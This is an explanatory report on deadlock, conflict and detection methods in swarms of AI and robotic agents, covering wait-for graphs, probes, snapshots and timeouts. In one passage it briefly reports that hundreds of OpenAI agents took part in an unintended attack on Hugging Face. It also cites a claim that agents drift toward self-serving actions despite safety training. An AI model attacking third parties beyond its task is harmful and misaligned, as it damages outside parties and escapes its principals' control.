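# Deadlock, Conflict and Arbitration in Swarms of Autonomous Agents

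## Agents that share resources: the setting and the vocabulary

Autonomous agents that work in the same place at the same time have to share resources. Coding agents share files and test machines, warehouse robots share aisles, and drones share airspace. These agents can block one another, spoil one another's work, or pursue incompatible outcomes. Designers of operating systems and databases met the first two problems decades ago, and economists have long studied people who want different things. Studying groups of AI agents requires both bodies of work, because the same two agents may be stuck in a queue and later disagree over a deadline.

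### Agents, principals and swarms

An agent is a program or robot that observes, decides and acts by itself towards an objective. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) requires an agent built on a language model to run a loop in which it plans a step, acts on its environment through tools, observes the result and repeats. A model that answers one prompt and stops does not meet this test. Self-driving cars and chess engines do, though they are much narrower agents. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) describes a difference between older software agents and those built on language models that affects how people can predict a group's behaviour. Programmers wrote down the older agents' beliefs, goals and plans, and could read them later. A language-model agent's behaviour comes from its training, prompt and tools,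 so nobody can look up what it will do when another agent holds the file it needs.

The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. An agent's local objective is what its own instructions or training direct it to achieve, as distinct from what the principal wants of the whole group. A swarm is a group of agents working at the same time in a shared environment. This definition omits the shared goal that *What is an "AI swarm"?* (CBS News, 2026) includes, because agents of rival firms at one loading dock get in each other's way just as much as agents with a common goal.

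*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, by Nicholas Carlini of the AI company Anthropic, describes sixteen agents, all running Anthropic's model Claude, that wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions. Each agent worked on its own copy of the code and sent its changes to a shared repository of the project's files. To claim a task, an agent wrote a text file into a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control software made the slower one pick another. No agent directed the others. Carlini was the principal, and he wanted a compiler that could build the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Each agent's local objective was to fix the bug or add the feature it had just picked.

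This worked well while the agents had hundreds of separate failing tests to choose from. But compiling the kernel was one giant task, so every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, and sixteen agents got no further than one would have. Carlini solved this by having GCC, an existing compiler, compile a random majority of the kernel's files and the new compiler compile the rest. The agents then found different bugs in different files and made progress again. The finished compiler had 100,000 lines and cost just under $20,000 in model use.

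Warehouse robots are a physical example of agents that share resources. *DeepFleet* (2025), a paper from Amazon Robotics, describes a warehouse floor as a graph, a set of locations joined by arrows for the moves that the layout permits. A central coordinator gives each robot a job, such as carrying a shelf unit from storage to a workstation. Each robot has a position, a heading, a goal location and sometimes a load, and it can drive forward, turn, load, unload or wait. Its local objective is to reach its goal, while Amazon's objective is to get orders out on time. These objectives can conflict, because a robot on the shortest path to its goal may hold up twenty others. *DeepFleet* lists congestion, deadlocks and traffic waves among the effects of hundreds of robots interacting on one floor. The paper's models learn from past data to predict how the robots will move. Infobae's *Amazon superó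 el millón de robots en sus depósitos* (2026) compares the models' role to that of traffic lights in a crowded city, and reports Amazon's figure of a 10% cut in the fleet's travel time. The fleet now numbers more than a million robots worldwide.

Software swarms have also grown well past sixteen. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* reports that hundreds of agents at Cursor, a maker of coding tools, have worked on one codebase for weeks. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI unleashed thousands of AI agents to study a Parkinson-like disease* (2026) describes a swarm in which each agent studied the effects of disrupting one gene in mouse brain cells, and the whole set finished in 32 minutes. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, another AI developer, which OpenAI had not intended. According to CBS News, roughly 1,200 agents were involved, and 700 of them eventually took part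 in the attack.

Progress does not increase in proportion to the number of agents. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that OpenAI used 10,000 agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics, and that the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown thinks 1,000 might have done nearly as well. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5, most of the gain came from increasing the number of agents from one to ten. Economists describe this effect with a "stepping on toes" parameter, λ. In the usual form of the model, *n* workers make progress *n*^λ times as fast as one, so λ = 1 means that workers don't get in each other's way. Toby Ord of Oxford University estimates that λ is between 0.5 and 0.7 for swarms of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which would make 100 agents 10 to 25 times as fast as one. The parameter combines the effects of waiting, overwritten work and steps that must be done in sequence, so it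 doesn't measure how much speed better coordination could recover.

Reid and colleagues consulted Australian firms in mid-2026 and found that few deliberately connect agents to one another outside coding. Agents that act for different people in a firm still interact through shared documents, calendars and codebases.

### Three troubles at one test machine

Suppose that two coding agents, A and B, need the same test machine.

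Agent A has reserved the machine and needs a set of test data before it can begin. Agent B has locked the data and is waiting for the machine, so neither test will ever start. Computer scientists call this severe form of blocking deadlock, though the exact definition takes more care. Deadlock doesn't depend on the agents' goals. A and B may work for the same team and want both tests to run. Somebody can notice the circular wait and make one agent release its resource, or a standing rule can prevent it by requiring every agent to reserve the machine before the data.

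Now suppose both agents log in without reserving anything. A installs version 3 of a software library and starts its tests. A minute later, B installs version 4. A's tests finish on time, but half of them ran against the wrong version. Neither agent waited for the other, and again both may want both tests to succeed. This is a conflict in the database sense, meaning that two operations or plans cannot both stand as they are, whatever the agents want. A lock would have prevented it, and so would giving each agent a private copy of the machine's software. It matters more that both agents use the same method than which one they use.

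Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, show that agents can fail to coordinate when they lack a shared convention. They trained one copy of the language model GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, under which cars pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. Although each model followed a good rule, the pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 trials on the same simulated road, compared with 2 of 40 for two untrained copies.

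Sharing the machine can cause a third kind of trouble. Suppose there is time for only one test run before tonight's release. A works for the payments team and B for the search team, and each team wants its own feature in the release. The reservation system works and neither agent overwrites anything, but they still disagree about who should get the run. This is a dispute, a conflict in which the agents also prefer different ways of settling it. It needs an arbiter, which is a person, program or rule whose decision settles the matter. An arbiter can decide better if it knows how much each team stands to lose, but both agents have reason to exaggerate.

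A remedy for one of these problems can fail to help with another, or even make it worse. Locks prevent collisions, but they make deadlock possible because agents must wait for one another. A coin toss works well for breaking a deadlock between teammates, but in the dispute over the release it gives the only slot to one team regardless of what either run was worth. Communication helps teammates most. Hammond and colleagues observe that when agents have the same preferences, one can announce what it will do and the rest can follow, since nobody gains by lying. Between the payments agent and the search agent, the message "mine is urgent" proves nothing, because either can send it whether or not it is true.

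Hammond and colleagues make the same main distinction in different terms. They call failure among agents with the same goal miscoordination, and failure among agents with different goals conflict, which this report calls dispute. By their test, agents share a goal only if they rank all outcomes identically, as teammates do when they can only win a prize together. Two agents that each want the same prize for themselves fail this test, because they disagree about who should get it. Two copies of one model with the same prompt and the same principal can therefore be in a dispute if the prompt tells each copy to get its own tests through first.

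*Institutional AI* (2026) argues that shared protocols and better error handling can reduce miscoordination, but that conflict follows from the agents' own incentives and returns whenever an action benefits the agent that takes it. It also claims that agents will drift towards such actions regardless of safety training. This strong claim treats agents as maximisers of a fixed objective, which language-model agents resemble only loosely. Even without that assumption, a better protocol does not change what the payments team wants. Hammond and colleagues add that miscoordination should fade as agents become more capable, whereas conflicts may get worse.

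### A little game theory

Game theory describes situations in which each agent's result depends on what the others do. Suppose A and B each choose the morning or the evening slot on the test machine. Both prefer the morning, but if they choose the same slot, both tests crash. The table gives A's result first, then B's.

| | B takes morning | B takes evening |
|---|---|---|
| **A takes morning** | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |
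| **A takes evening** | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |

- **Utility** is a number that expresses how highly an agent's objective ranks an outcome. For A, the morning slot to itself has utility 3 and a crash has utility 0.
- **Private information** is anything relevant that one agent knows and the others, or the arbiter, do not. Only B may know that its test could wait until Monday.
- A **best response** is the choice that gives an agent the most, given what the others do. If B takes the morning, A's best response is the evening, since 1 is more than 0.
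- A **dominant strategy** is a choice that is best for an agent whatever the others do. The table contains none, but if the machine served jobs marked "urgent" first and the mark were free, marking every job urgent would be dominant.
- An **equilibrium** is a set of choices, one per agent, in which each is a best response to the rest. "A morning, B evening" is an equilibrium, and so is the reverse.
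- An outcome is **Pareto efficient** if no available alternative makes one agent better off without making another worse off. A crash is not efficient, because either way of splitting the slots improves on it for both.

Both ways of splitting the slots are efficient equilibria, but A prefers one and B prefers the other. Requiring efficiency rules out the crash but doesn't settle which split to use.

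### Why a few hundred agents is a range of its own

A program can easily keep track of a few hundred agents. For 300 warehouse robots, storing each one's position, heading, goal and load takes 1,200 values. If any robot might be waiting for any other, the program has 300 × 299 = 89,700 possible waits to record, which an ordinary laptop can search in a fraction of a second.

People fall behind much sooner. In *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed fourteen developers experienced in running coding agents side by side. Most ran two to four at once. The maximums they reported ranged from three to eight, although one developer also described sending small, isolated problems to twenty cloud sessions. Even at these numbers, they missed agents that had stalled or were waiting for an answer. Reading speed alone explains much of this. Long and colleagues cite measurements of coding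 agents writing 34 to 47 tokens (word fragments) a second, while an adult reads about 5. Some 1,900 to 2,600 people would be needed to keep up with three hundred agents writing nonstop at that pace.

Better displays help developers supervise agents, within limits. Long and colleagues gave sixteen developers a planning tool and a dashboard that showed which agent needed attention. The developers completed tasks at a 63% higher rate and followed, on average, one more agent at peak. They did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting an agent that had gone wrong. The tasks were short, so the study does not show how well the gain would last over a working week.

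In robotics, "fan-out" is the number of robots that one person can supervise at a required level of performance. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, stress that it varies with the task, the controls and how the swarm behaves. They showed 34 people short clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones, made one drone vanish partway through, and asked for its colour. Small changes in the number of drones from one clip to the next hardly affected accuracy, but accuracy fell when the number jumped by eight. Hunt and colleagues note that software could often report a missing drone. An operator's time would then go mostly to assigning work and dealing with new problems, and a swarm of hundreds can produce many new problems at once. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) treats human attention as the scarce resource,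 since a supervisor with hundreds of agents has to choose which few to look at.

The lower edge of the range is therefore fairly firm, at about the point where one person can no longer read what the agents are doing. The upper edge is less definite. Computer memory could also hold the state of ten thousand agents, but reports from that many are harder to keep current. Very large populations are also more likely to span many organisations, and Reid and colleagues note that no central authority governs the agents on the open internet. In a swarm of a few hundred agents within one organisation, a single monitor can still observe every agent. It can see that A holds the test machine and B is waiting for it, but how much the slot is worth to either team is private information, so the monitor has to rely on what the agents report.

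## What deadlock is, and what only looks like it

An agent that waits for a test machine while another agent uses it is usually just in a queue, and gets its turn when the other finishes. In a deadlock, each agent in a set waits for something that only another agent in the set can provide, so none of them can ever proceed. Two agents in a swarm of three hundred can be deadlocked while the others keep working, although the others can't use whatever the two are holding.

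### Four conditions and five philosophers

*System Deadlocks* (Coffman, Elphick and Shoshani, 1971) gave four conditions that must all hold before programs can deadlock over resources. A puzzle in Edsger Dijkstra's *Hierarchical Ordering of Sequential Processes* illustrates all four. Five philosophers sit in a circle with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. Suppose they all follow the obvious program of picking up the left fork, then the right, eating, and putting both down. If all five get hungry at the same moment, each picks up the left fork and waits for the right one, which a neighbour is holding. Dijkstra called this the deadly embrace.

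Mutual exclusion means only one agent can use a resource at a time, as with a fork. Hold and wait means agents keep what they have while they wait for more, as each philosopher keeps the left fork. No preemption means nobody can take a resource from its holder by force. Circular wait means a closed chain of agents has formed, each waiting for something the next one holds. The first three conditions are usually standing rules of a system, whereas a circular wait arises at a particular moment, so the philosophers may eat for years before they all reach for their left forks at once.

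Removing any one of the four conditions prevents deadlock, at a price that depends on the condition.

With ten forks on the table, nobody has to share, so mutual exclusion is gone. Software can often remove it too, by giving each agent its own copy of a file. Coffman and colleagues point out that this doesn't work for every resource, since agents cannot safely share a file that one of them is updating.

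Hold and wait disappears if a philosopher must take both forks in a single action or take neither. Anyone with a fork is then eating and will eventually finish. The drawback is that resources sit idle, since an agent that needs the test machine only for the last ten minutes of a five-hour job has to reserve it for all five hours.

The philosophers can remove the no-preemption condition by agreeing that anyone who fails to get the right fork puts the left one back. Coffman and colleagues recommend this only for resources whose state is easy to save and restore, such as a processor. An agent that must give up a file halfway through rewriting it may lose its work.

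Circular wait is impossible if the forks are numbered 1 to 5 and each philosopher has to pick up the lower-numbered of their two forks first. Four philosophers still start with the left fork, but the fifth, who sits between forks 5 and 1, has to start with fork 1. In a circular wait, each philosopher would hold a fork with a lower number than the one they were waiting for, so the numbers would have to keep rising all the way round the circle and still return to the first one, which is impossible. The rule of reserving the test machine before the test data works for the same reason.

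Robots and cars fit the scheme if space counts as a resource, because a vehicle occupies one space while it waits for the next. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Müller, 2025) gives one-way warehouse aisles as an example of prevention, because robots in them can't meet head-on. One-way traffic can still form a circle of waiting vehicles, as in an example from Coffman and colleagues where cars moving round a square block one another at its four corners.

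### Cycles and knots

A wait-for graph has one node per agent and an arrow from each waiting agent to the agent it waits for. Take five coding agents:

- A has the test machine and waits for test data that B has locked.
- B will unlock the data once C has reviewed B's latest change.
- C will review nothing until it has run its own tests on A's machine.
- D also wants A's machine, and nobody wants anything from D.
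- E is writing documentation and waits for nobody.

The arrows run A → B → C → A, with another from D to A, and E is unconnected. A, B and C are deadlocked because they form a cycle. D is outside the cycle, since no arrow leads to it, but it is also stuck because it needs the machine that A will never give up. Stopping A would free the machine for C, and the others could then proceed in turn, but stopping D would not free any other agent. Knapp (1987), in *Deadlock Detection in Distributed Databases*, warns that a program that looks only for cycles may never report an agent in D's position as deadlocked.

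Now suppose B can accept a review from either C or E. The graph gains an arrow from B to E and still has the cycle, but the deadlock is gone. E finishes its page and reviews B's change, B unlocks the data, A runs its tests, and C and D get the machine in turn.

Deadlock depends on whether a waiting agent needs everything it has asked for or just one of those things. If it needs everything, a single arrow to a deadlocked agent keeps it stuck, so any cycle means deadlock. If any one will do, the agent is stuck only when all its arrows lead to stuck agents. This kind of deadlock requires a knot, a set of two or more nodes in which every node can reach every other and no path leads out. A, B and C are not a knot, because B has a path out to E.

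Suppose E decides, before reviewing anything, that it also needs the test machine. E now waits for A, so A, B, C and E form a knot and are all stuck, even though B still has two possible reviewers. Under Knapp's rule for such waits, an agent is deadlocked if it is in a knot or can reach only deadlocked agents. D is outside the knot because no path leads back to it, but it is deadlocked too because its only path leads into the knot.

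When resources are interchangeable, agents can wait in a cycle without being deadlocked. If there were two identical test machines, an agent waiting for either could proceed once one of the holders finished, and that holder might be outside the cycle. Coffman and colleagues therefore treat a cycle as proof of deadlock only when there is one resource of each type.

Many real requests mix the two kinds of wait. Suppose that, while E was still writing documentation, B needed either C's review or both E's review and D's approval, and D would approve nothing until it had run its tests. The full graph has no knot, because B has an arrow to E and E is free. B is still stuck, because E's review is useless without D's approval. In *A Graph-Theoretic Characterization of AND-OR Deadlocks*, Barbosa and Benevides gave an exact test for such cases. For each alternative open to an agent, the test keeps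 one arrow to something that alternative requires. They proved that a deadlock exists exactly when some choice of arrows contains a knot. Here, choosing C for B's first alternative and D for its second leaves A, B, C and D in a knot.

A correct graph of the agents can still mislead, because an answer may already be on its way. If E sends its review and then asks for the test machine, every agent is briefly waiting and every path stays inside the group. Two seconds later the review arrives and B can continue. For cases where each agent needs only one of the answers it is waiting for, *Distributed Deadlock Detection* (Chandy, Haas and Misra, 1983) therefore defines a set of agents as deadlocked only if all of them are idle, each waits only for members of the set, and no messages are in transit between them.

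### Other ways of getting nowhere

In a livelock, agents keep reacting to each other but make no progress. Müller describes two storage machines that want the same shelf. Each backs away to let the other pass, then both return and back away again. The philosophers can also livelock if everyone who can't get a right fork puts the left one back, since all five may then pick up and put down their left forks in unison for ever. Livelock is hard to recognise when each step looks useful. One coding agent may change a function to satisfy a style checker while another changes it back to satisfy a test, so each edit passes the check it was meant to pass. For the first hour, their log may look much the same as that of two agents gradually agreeing on a design.

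Oscillation is a return to earlier states. Müller counts it as livelock when it impedes progress, but notes that agents can also dodge one another endlessly without returning to an earlier state. His most awkward example comes from Jäger and Nebel's work on coordinating robots. A program resolves one deadlock by changing which robot has to wait, this causes a second deadlock, and resolving the second restores the first. An observer who saw the robots during either deadlock would be correct to report it, but the larger fault is in how the program resolves deadlocks.

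Starvation means that one agent waits forever while others proceed. Dijkstra's own solution to the puzzle prevents deadlock by letting philosophers eat only when both forks are free. As he admitted, two neighbours can still starve the philosopher between them. If they take turns eating, each starting before the other stops, the philosopher in the middle never finds both forks free. The wait-for graph never contains a cycle. D in the coding example isn't starving, although it waits forever while E works. A starving agent's resource keeps becoming free and going to other agents, but the machine D is waiting for never becomes free. A fair queue would therefore help a starving agent but not D.

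A crashed peer can also keep an agent waiting forever. If B waits only for C and C has crashed, there is an arrow from B to C but no cycle, and the remedy is to restart C. But other agents observe only silence, and if messages may take any finite time to arrive, as Chandy and colleagues assume, no length of silence proves that the sender has crashed. If the crashed agent left a lock behind, restarting it without clearing the lock changes nothing.

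Slowness is even harder to rule out. Suppose that B waits for E, and E is running a loop that will end in ten minutes or never. To tell which, a monitor would have to solve the halting problem, which means predicting whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, and no general method can do that. Chandy and colleagues don't count this case as deadlock, since a running agent may still send its answer. A program can therefore check for deadlock as they define it, but their definition leaves out some agents that will wait for ever. A time limit can end those waits, but any limit is a guess, and it will sometimes cut off an agent that needed one more minute.

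### Why one good look is enough for deadlock

In *Distributed Snapshots*, Chandy and Lamport (1985) call a property stable if, once it is true of a system, it stays true in every state the system can later reach. Deadlock is stable because no agent in the deadlocked set can move until another agent in the set has moved. A single accurate record of the agents, their waits and the messages in transit is therefore enough to establish deadlock. Chandy and Lamport add that deadlock is not strictly stable if somebody breaks it, so they treat each restart as a new phase of the computation.

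A record of a single moment cannot establish starvation. A hungry philosopher beside an eating neighbour looks the same whether the forks will come free in a minute or never. Two storage machines backing away from each other may be on their first attempt or their thousandth, and a small difference in timing may let one of them through. Whether a system is only slow also depends on what happens next. The record can show that an agent has crashed, but whether others wait for it forever depends on whether anyone restarts it.

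Livelock can also be stable, if the system has no way out of the loop. Chandy and Lamport treat endless, useless cycling as stable even though messages still pass. To establish that there is no way out, an engineer must know what each agent will do in every state it might reach, as well as which agents are waiting for which. That is sometimes possible for a fixed program, but not for a language-model agent.

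### Waits that exist only in prose

A monitor can read a database's wait-for graph from its record of locks. Dependencies between language-model agents, however, are often expressed in natural language. One agent may be instructed to write the user guide "once the commands are final", while another is instructed to settle the commands "once the guide shows which ones confuse people". Each is waiting for the other, though both may still be producing output, such as notes about the delay. Because neither holds a lock, a monitor that checks only locks would not detect the deadlock.

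An agent may also be wrong about its own situation. It may believe that it has asked for a review when it only wrote the request in its private notes, or the review may be sitting unread in a shared folder. The graph of what the agents think they are waiting for then differs from the graph of what they need. An agent that is waiting because of a false belief makes no more progress than one in a real deadlock, but a correct message is enough to release it.

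Mutual exclusion, one of the four conditions, has little meaning here because the agents are not competing for anything. Fifty of them could read the finished list of commands at the same time. Deadlock is still meaningful, since Chandy and colleagues define it for processes that only exchange messages and have no explicit resources.

The hold-and-wait condition still applies if "holding" means withholding. The first agent withholds the guide until it has the commands, and the second does the reverse. The no-preemption condition is harder to apply. Nobody can seize a guide that doesn't exist yet, so in that sense the condition always holds. But while an idle process in the classical model stays idle until its message arrives, a language-model agent that is still running can easily abandon the wait. It can guess at the commands, ask somebody else, or decide that a draft will do. Whether it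 does so depends on its prompt and training, so a deadlock between such agents may end without outside help. This means the deadlock is not strictly stable, and an hour-old record of it may be out of date.

Deadlock has its clearest meaning when it refers to circular wait, provided that each agent really needs what it is waiting for. But some groups of agents stall without any circle. Müller traces the idea of deadlock back to the eleventh-century philosopher al-Ghazālī, who imagined a thirsty man unable to choose between two identical glasses of water. Nobody is keeping either glass from him, so he isn't deadlocked in the modern sense. Language-model agents can stall in a similar way. In *DPBench* (2026), a test of agents that compete for shared resources, the agents' actions showed a habit of waiting by default more than they showed circular wait.

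Designers can give deadlock a clear meaning again by writing waits as explicit steps instead of prose. In *SyncPlan* (2026), a coordinator writes each wait into the plan as a separate step, and software holds the agent there until the condition is met. Each wait for another agent becomes an arrow in a graph, and the software requests a new plan whenever it finds a cycle. A plan can also include a wait for an enemy to come into view. Because that wait is not for a teammate, the agent could wait forever without a cycle appearing.

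*Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026) describes a rule that stops cycles from forming. An agent that asks another a question sleeps until the reply comes. If the other agent was itself asleep, the question wakes it and cancels its wait. Every new wait is therefore for an agent that is awake and waiting for nobody, so it can't complete a cycle. In Coffman's terms, the rule removes the no-preemption condition by letting a question interrupt a wait. It does not prevent livelock, because two agents could keep waking each other with questions and never answer any.

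## How a deadlock is detected

Once a program has an accurate wait-for graph, it can find a deadlock in a fraction of a second. Getting an accurate graph is much harder, because agents may not report their waits, and their reports may arrive late. Detection methods differ mainly in where they get the graph's arrows and how well they tolerate wrong ones.

### Searching from one place

The simplest detector is a central monitor. Each agent tells it when a wait for another agent begins and ends, and the monitor keeps a list of the current arrows. To look for a cycle, it can run a depth-first search:

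1. Start at any unchecked agent and follow an arrow to the next agent, then an arrow from there, and so on, keeping a list of the agents on the current path.
2. If an arrow leads to an agent already on the path, report the part of the path from that agent onwards as a cycle.
3. If an agent has no untried arrows, mark it as checked and step back to the agent before it. Ignore arrows that lead to checked agents.
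4. Stop when every agent is checked.

In the five-agent example, A waits for B, B waits for C, and C waits for A. D also waits for A, while E works. A search that starts at D visits A, B and C, then reaches A again, so it reports the cycle A, B, C and leaves out D.

The search handles each agent and each arrow once, so it takes at most 600 steps for 300 agents that each wait for at most one other.

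Another method also detects agents in D's position. The monitor crosses out every agent that waits for nobody, then every agent whose arrows all lead to crossed-out agents, and repeats this until nothing changes. Here it crosses out only E, so the stuck agents are A, B, C and D. For either-or waits, the monitor instead crosses out an agent as soon as one of its alternatives is crossed out. If B can accept a review from C or E, the monitor crosses out E, then B, then A, then C and D, so nobody is stuck.

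Knapp prefers to spread detection across a distributed database because a central detector can fail or become a bottleneck. He also cites evidence that more than 90% of cycles in typical database applications involve only two transactions, so reporting every wait to a distant central detector is mostly wasted effort. These objections matter less for a few hundred language-model agents. If each of 300 agents started or ended a wait every ten seconds, a central detector would receive 30 short messages a second. If it crashed, the agents could keep working, and a replacement could query them to find out what each was waiting for.

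A central monitor can still miss stalled agents, because it searches for cycles in its record of which agent is waiting for which. In *DPBench*, the agents that stalled by waiting out of habit were often not in a circular wait.

### Passing probes from agent to agent

Sometimes no single program can collect all the waits, for example because the agents run on machines owned by different firms. The agents can then find a cycle by passing short messages, called probes, along the arrows. Chandy and colleagues published this method, called edge chasing, in 1983. In a database, the programs that manage each site's locks pass the probes for the agents.

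A probe (*i*, *j*, *k*) is part of a check on whether agent *i* is deadlocked. Agent *j* sends it to agent *k* because *j* is waiting for *k*. Agent *k* accepts the probe only if *k* is also waiting, has not yet answered *j*, and has not already recorded that *i* depends on *k*. It then records this dependency and forwards the probe to every agent it is waiting for. If a probe returns to *i*, then *i* is deadlocked.

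| Step | Check on A | Check on D |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A → B: B notes that A depends on it | D → A: A notes that D depends on it |
| 2 | B → C: C notes that A depends on it | A → B: B notes that D depends on it |
| 3 | C → A: the probe is back, so A is deadlocked | B → C: C notes that D depends on it |
| 4 | | C → A: A already has this note and discards the probe |

D's probe cannot return, because no agent waits for D. D must still be told that it is stuck, so Chandy and colleagues suggest that the site detecting a deadlock inform every agent waiting for the deadlocked agent. E is working, so it starts no probe and would discard any that reached it. An agent that resumes work erases its notes, since they may no longer be true.

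Detecting a deadlock of *m* processes across *n* sites takes at most *m*(*n* − 1)/2 messages, according to lecture notes from Rohini College of Engineering and Technology. For A, B and C on three separate machines, the limit is three messages, the number in the table.

Chandy and colleagues have a different procedure for agents that need only one of several answers. A waiting agent starts the check by sending a query to every agent that could release it. When a waiting agent receives its first query, it passes the query on in the same way and replies only after it has received replies to all the queries it sent. It replies immediately to any later query from the same check. Working agents do not reply. The agent that started the check is deadlocked if it gets a reply to every query it sent.

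Suppose A starts a check while B can accept a review from C or E. A queries B, and B queries C and E. C queries A, gets an immediate reply and replies to B. But E is busy writing and sends nothing, so B never replies to A, and A correctly reports no deadlock. If E were waiting for A instead, E would also reply to B, B would reply to A, and A would report a deadlock.

### Timeouts

Many systems use a timer instead of a graph, and treat an agent as stuck once it has waited longer than a set limit. This doesn't require knowing which agent is waiting for which, and it also catches waits for a crashed agent, which form no cycle. But a timer measures only how long an agent has waited, so it can mistake a long wait for a deadlock when a language-model agent is slow but still working.

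Suppose a code review takes between thirty seconds and twelve minutes, depending on how much the model has to read. A five-minute limit would cut off many healthy reviews, while a fifteen-minute limit would let every real deadlock last that long. Waits also add up along a chain. If A waits for B, B waits for C, and B and C each need ten minutes of work, A waits twenty minutes even though both are on schedule. A limit that suits one model call can therefore be too short for an agent that waits on a chain of others.

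Timeouts can also hide real deadlocks. *Correct Black-Box Monitors for Distributed Deadlock Detection* (Rowicki, Francalanza and Scalas, 2025) points out that some requests in a busy system time out even without a deadlock, so engineers can easily mistake a deadlock for a temporary slowdown.

A timer works better as a signal to check the graph. After thirty seconds, for example, a monitor can search for a cycle and interrupt an agent only if it finds one. An agent waiting for a slow agent is then left alone. The search does not catch a model call that never returns, because the agent that made the call still appears to be working.

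Even designs that rule out deadlock in advance have this problem. In *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (2026), a designer or a planning model writes the whole workflow as one description of who sends what to whom. Software then derives each agent's program from this description in a way that guarantees no deadlock. The paper leaves to future work how to handle model calls that never return, and predicts that timeouts will be essential.

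### Phantom deadlocks

Suppose A has told the monitor that it is waiting for data B has locked. B unlocks the data and tells A, which starts its tests. B then asks for the test machine that A is using and reports that it is waiting for A. If A's report that it has stopped waiting arrives late, the monitor's graph has an arrow from A to B and another from B to A. The monitor then announces a deadlock, although the two agents never waited for each other at the same time. A false finding like this, caused by delayed messages or an outdated graph, is called a phantom deadlock.

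Detectors without a central monitor can make the same mistake. In path-pushing, sites send each other whole chains of waits and join them. Florida State University's *Lecture #9* says that one such algorithm can report false deadlocks because the sites record their waits at different times.

Rowicki and colleagues found a phantom deadlock in their first design, which sent probes forward along the arrows. In their example, A waits for B, B waits for C, and C is working. B's monitor sends a probe to C. Before the probe arrives, C answers B and then asks A for something. C is now waiting for A, so the probe travels on to A and back to B. B's monitor reports a deadlock, although C's answer is already on its way to B and arrives just afterwards.

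They suspect that the 1983 algorithm avoids this only because of an unstated assumption, such as that probes arrive instantly. But its published rules appear to cover the case, because C would discard a probe from an agent it had already answered.

A consistent snapshot prevents phantoms by recording the waits and the messages in transit so that the two records agree. In Chandy and Lamport's method, one agent records its own waits and sends a marker to every agent it can write to. When an agent first receives a marker, it immediately records its waits and sends out markers of its own. From then on, it records as in transit any ordinary message that arrives from another agent before that agent's marker.

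The method relies on messages from one agent to another arriving in the order they were sent. In the example, if B's record shows it waiting for A, then B has already sent A a message about the data, and that message travels ahead of B's marker. Either A received it before making its own record, and so was no longer waiting, or the snapshot lists it as in transit. In both cases the monitor removes the arrow from A to B. No agent has to stop work while this happens.

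Detecting a deadlock is easier when all of a swarm's messages pass through one server. The server's log records every request and answer in a single order, so a monitor can rebuild the graph as it stood at any point in the log.

Snapshots do not help when an agent gives up its wait just after the snapshot is taken. Knapp notes that if transactions can abort spontaneously, no detector can guarantee that it reports only genuine deadlocks. Databases can limit the problem with two-phase locking, which forbids a transaction from taking new locks after it has released one. Under this rule, phantoms arise only from spontaneous aborts. In the example, B broke this rule by unlocking the data and then asking for the machine.

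Language-model agents can give up waiting, so a monitor should ask the agents in the cycle whether they are still waiting before it interrupts any of them.

### Monitors that see only messages

Rowicki and colleagues designed their final detector for services whose code may be impossible to inspect. Each service sends requests to other services and waits for the responses. Each service has a separate monitor that relays its incoming and outgoing messages and detects waits only from this traffic. The monitors also send probes to each other, so the system needs no central component.

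These probes travel backwards, from a service that has yet to answer to the one waiting for it. When a service sends a request, its monitor creates a unique number for that wait. Suppose A has sent a request to B, B has sent one to C, and C now sends one to A. Since A is already waiting, its monitor sends a probe with A's number to C's monitor. C's monitor passes it to B's, because B is waiting for C, and B's monitor passes it to A's. A's monitor recognises the number of its current wait and reports a deadlock. If A had received its answer in the meantime, its monitor would have deleted the number and ignored the probe. A backward probe also takes the same route as the answer, so it cannot overtake an answer sent earlier.

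Rowicki and colleagues proved three properties of these monitors:

- **Transparency:** the monitors do not change what the services can do. The services can still reach every state they could reach without monitors, and any state they reach with monitors leads to one they could have reached without them.
- **Soundness:** every deadlock that a monitor reports is real.
- **Completeness:** whenever there is a deadlock, the monitors can go on to report one. If every part of the system eventually gets its turn to run, they will report it.

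Without the transparency test, a monitor could pass the other two tests by blocking all traffic in a healthy system, because the system would then never deadlock over its own requests. Rowicki and colleagues used Coq, a program that verifies each logical step, to check all of the proofs except the last step of the argument that a report will eventually come.

The proofs assume that each service handles one request at a time, finishing it before taking the next. While handling a request, a service may ask one other service for help and wait. It must also finish in a finite number of steps unless it is waiting for another service.

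A language-model coding agent fits this description if it takes one task at a time, calls a reviewing agent as it would call a tool, and waits for the review before doing anything else. A lead agent that sends out ten assistants at once does not, because it has ten requests open. If it needs all ten answers, preliminary results suggest that small changes to the algorithm would be enough. If any one answer will do, detecting a deadlock is harder, because the messages alone may not show that the other nine are optional.

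A program that manages locks breaks the assumption too, because it must leave one agent's request open while it listens for another agent to release the lock. Carlini's compiler agents claimed tasks through files in a shared folder, so message monitors would have had nothing to watch.

Timeouts are another difficulty because if a service times out on a request without notifying its monitor, the monitor still counts it as waiting. Rowicki and colleagues think error-free detection may be impossible in this case unless the monitor is notified.

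The tool DDMon monitors programs written in Erlang and Elixir, two languages common in telecommunications and web services. In tests on randomly generated systems of 16 to 11,000 services, about 30% of the runs deadlocked. The monitors tripled the total number of messages, because every message had to pass through both the sender's monitor and the receiver's. The overhead is smaller than this suggests, since a monitor usually runs on the same machine as its service and does very little work per message.

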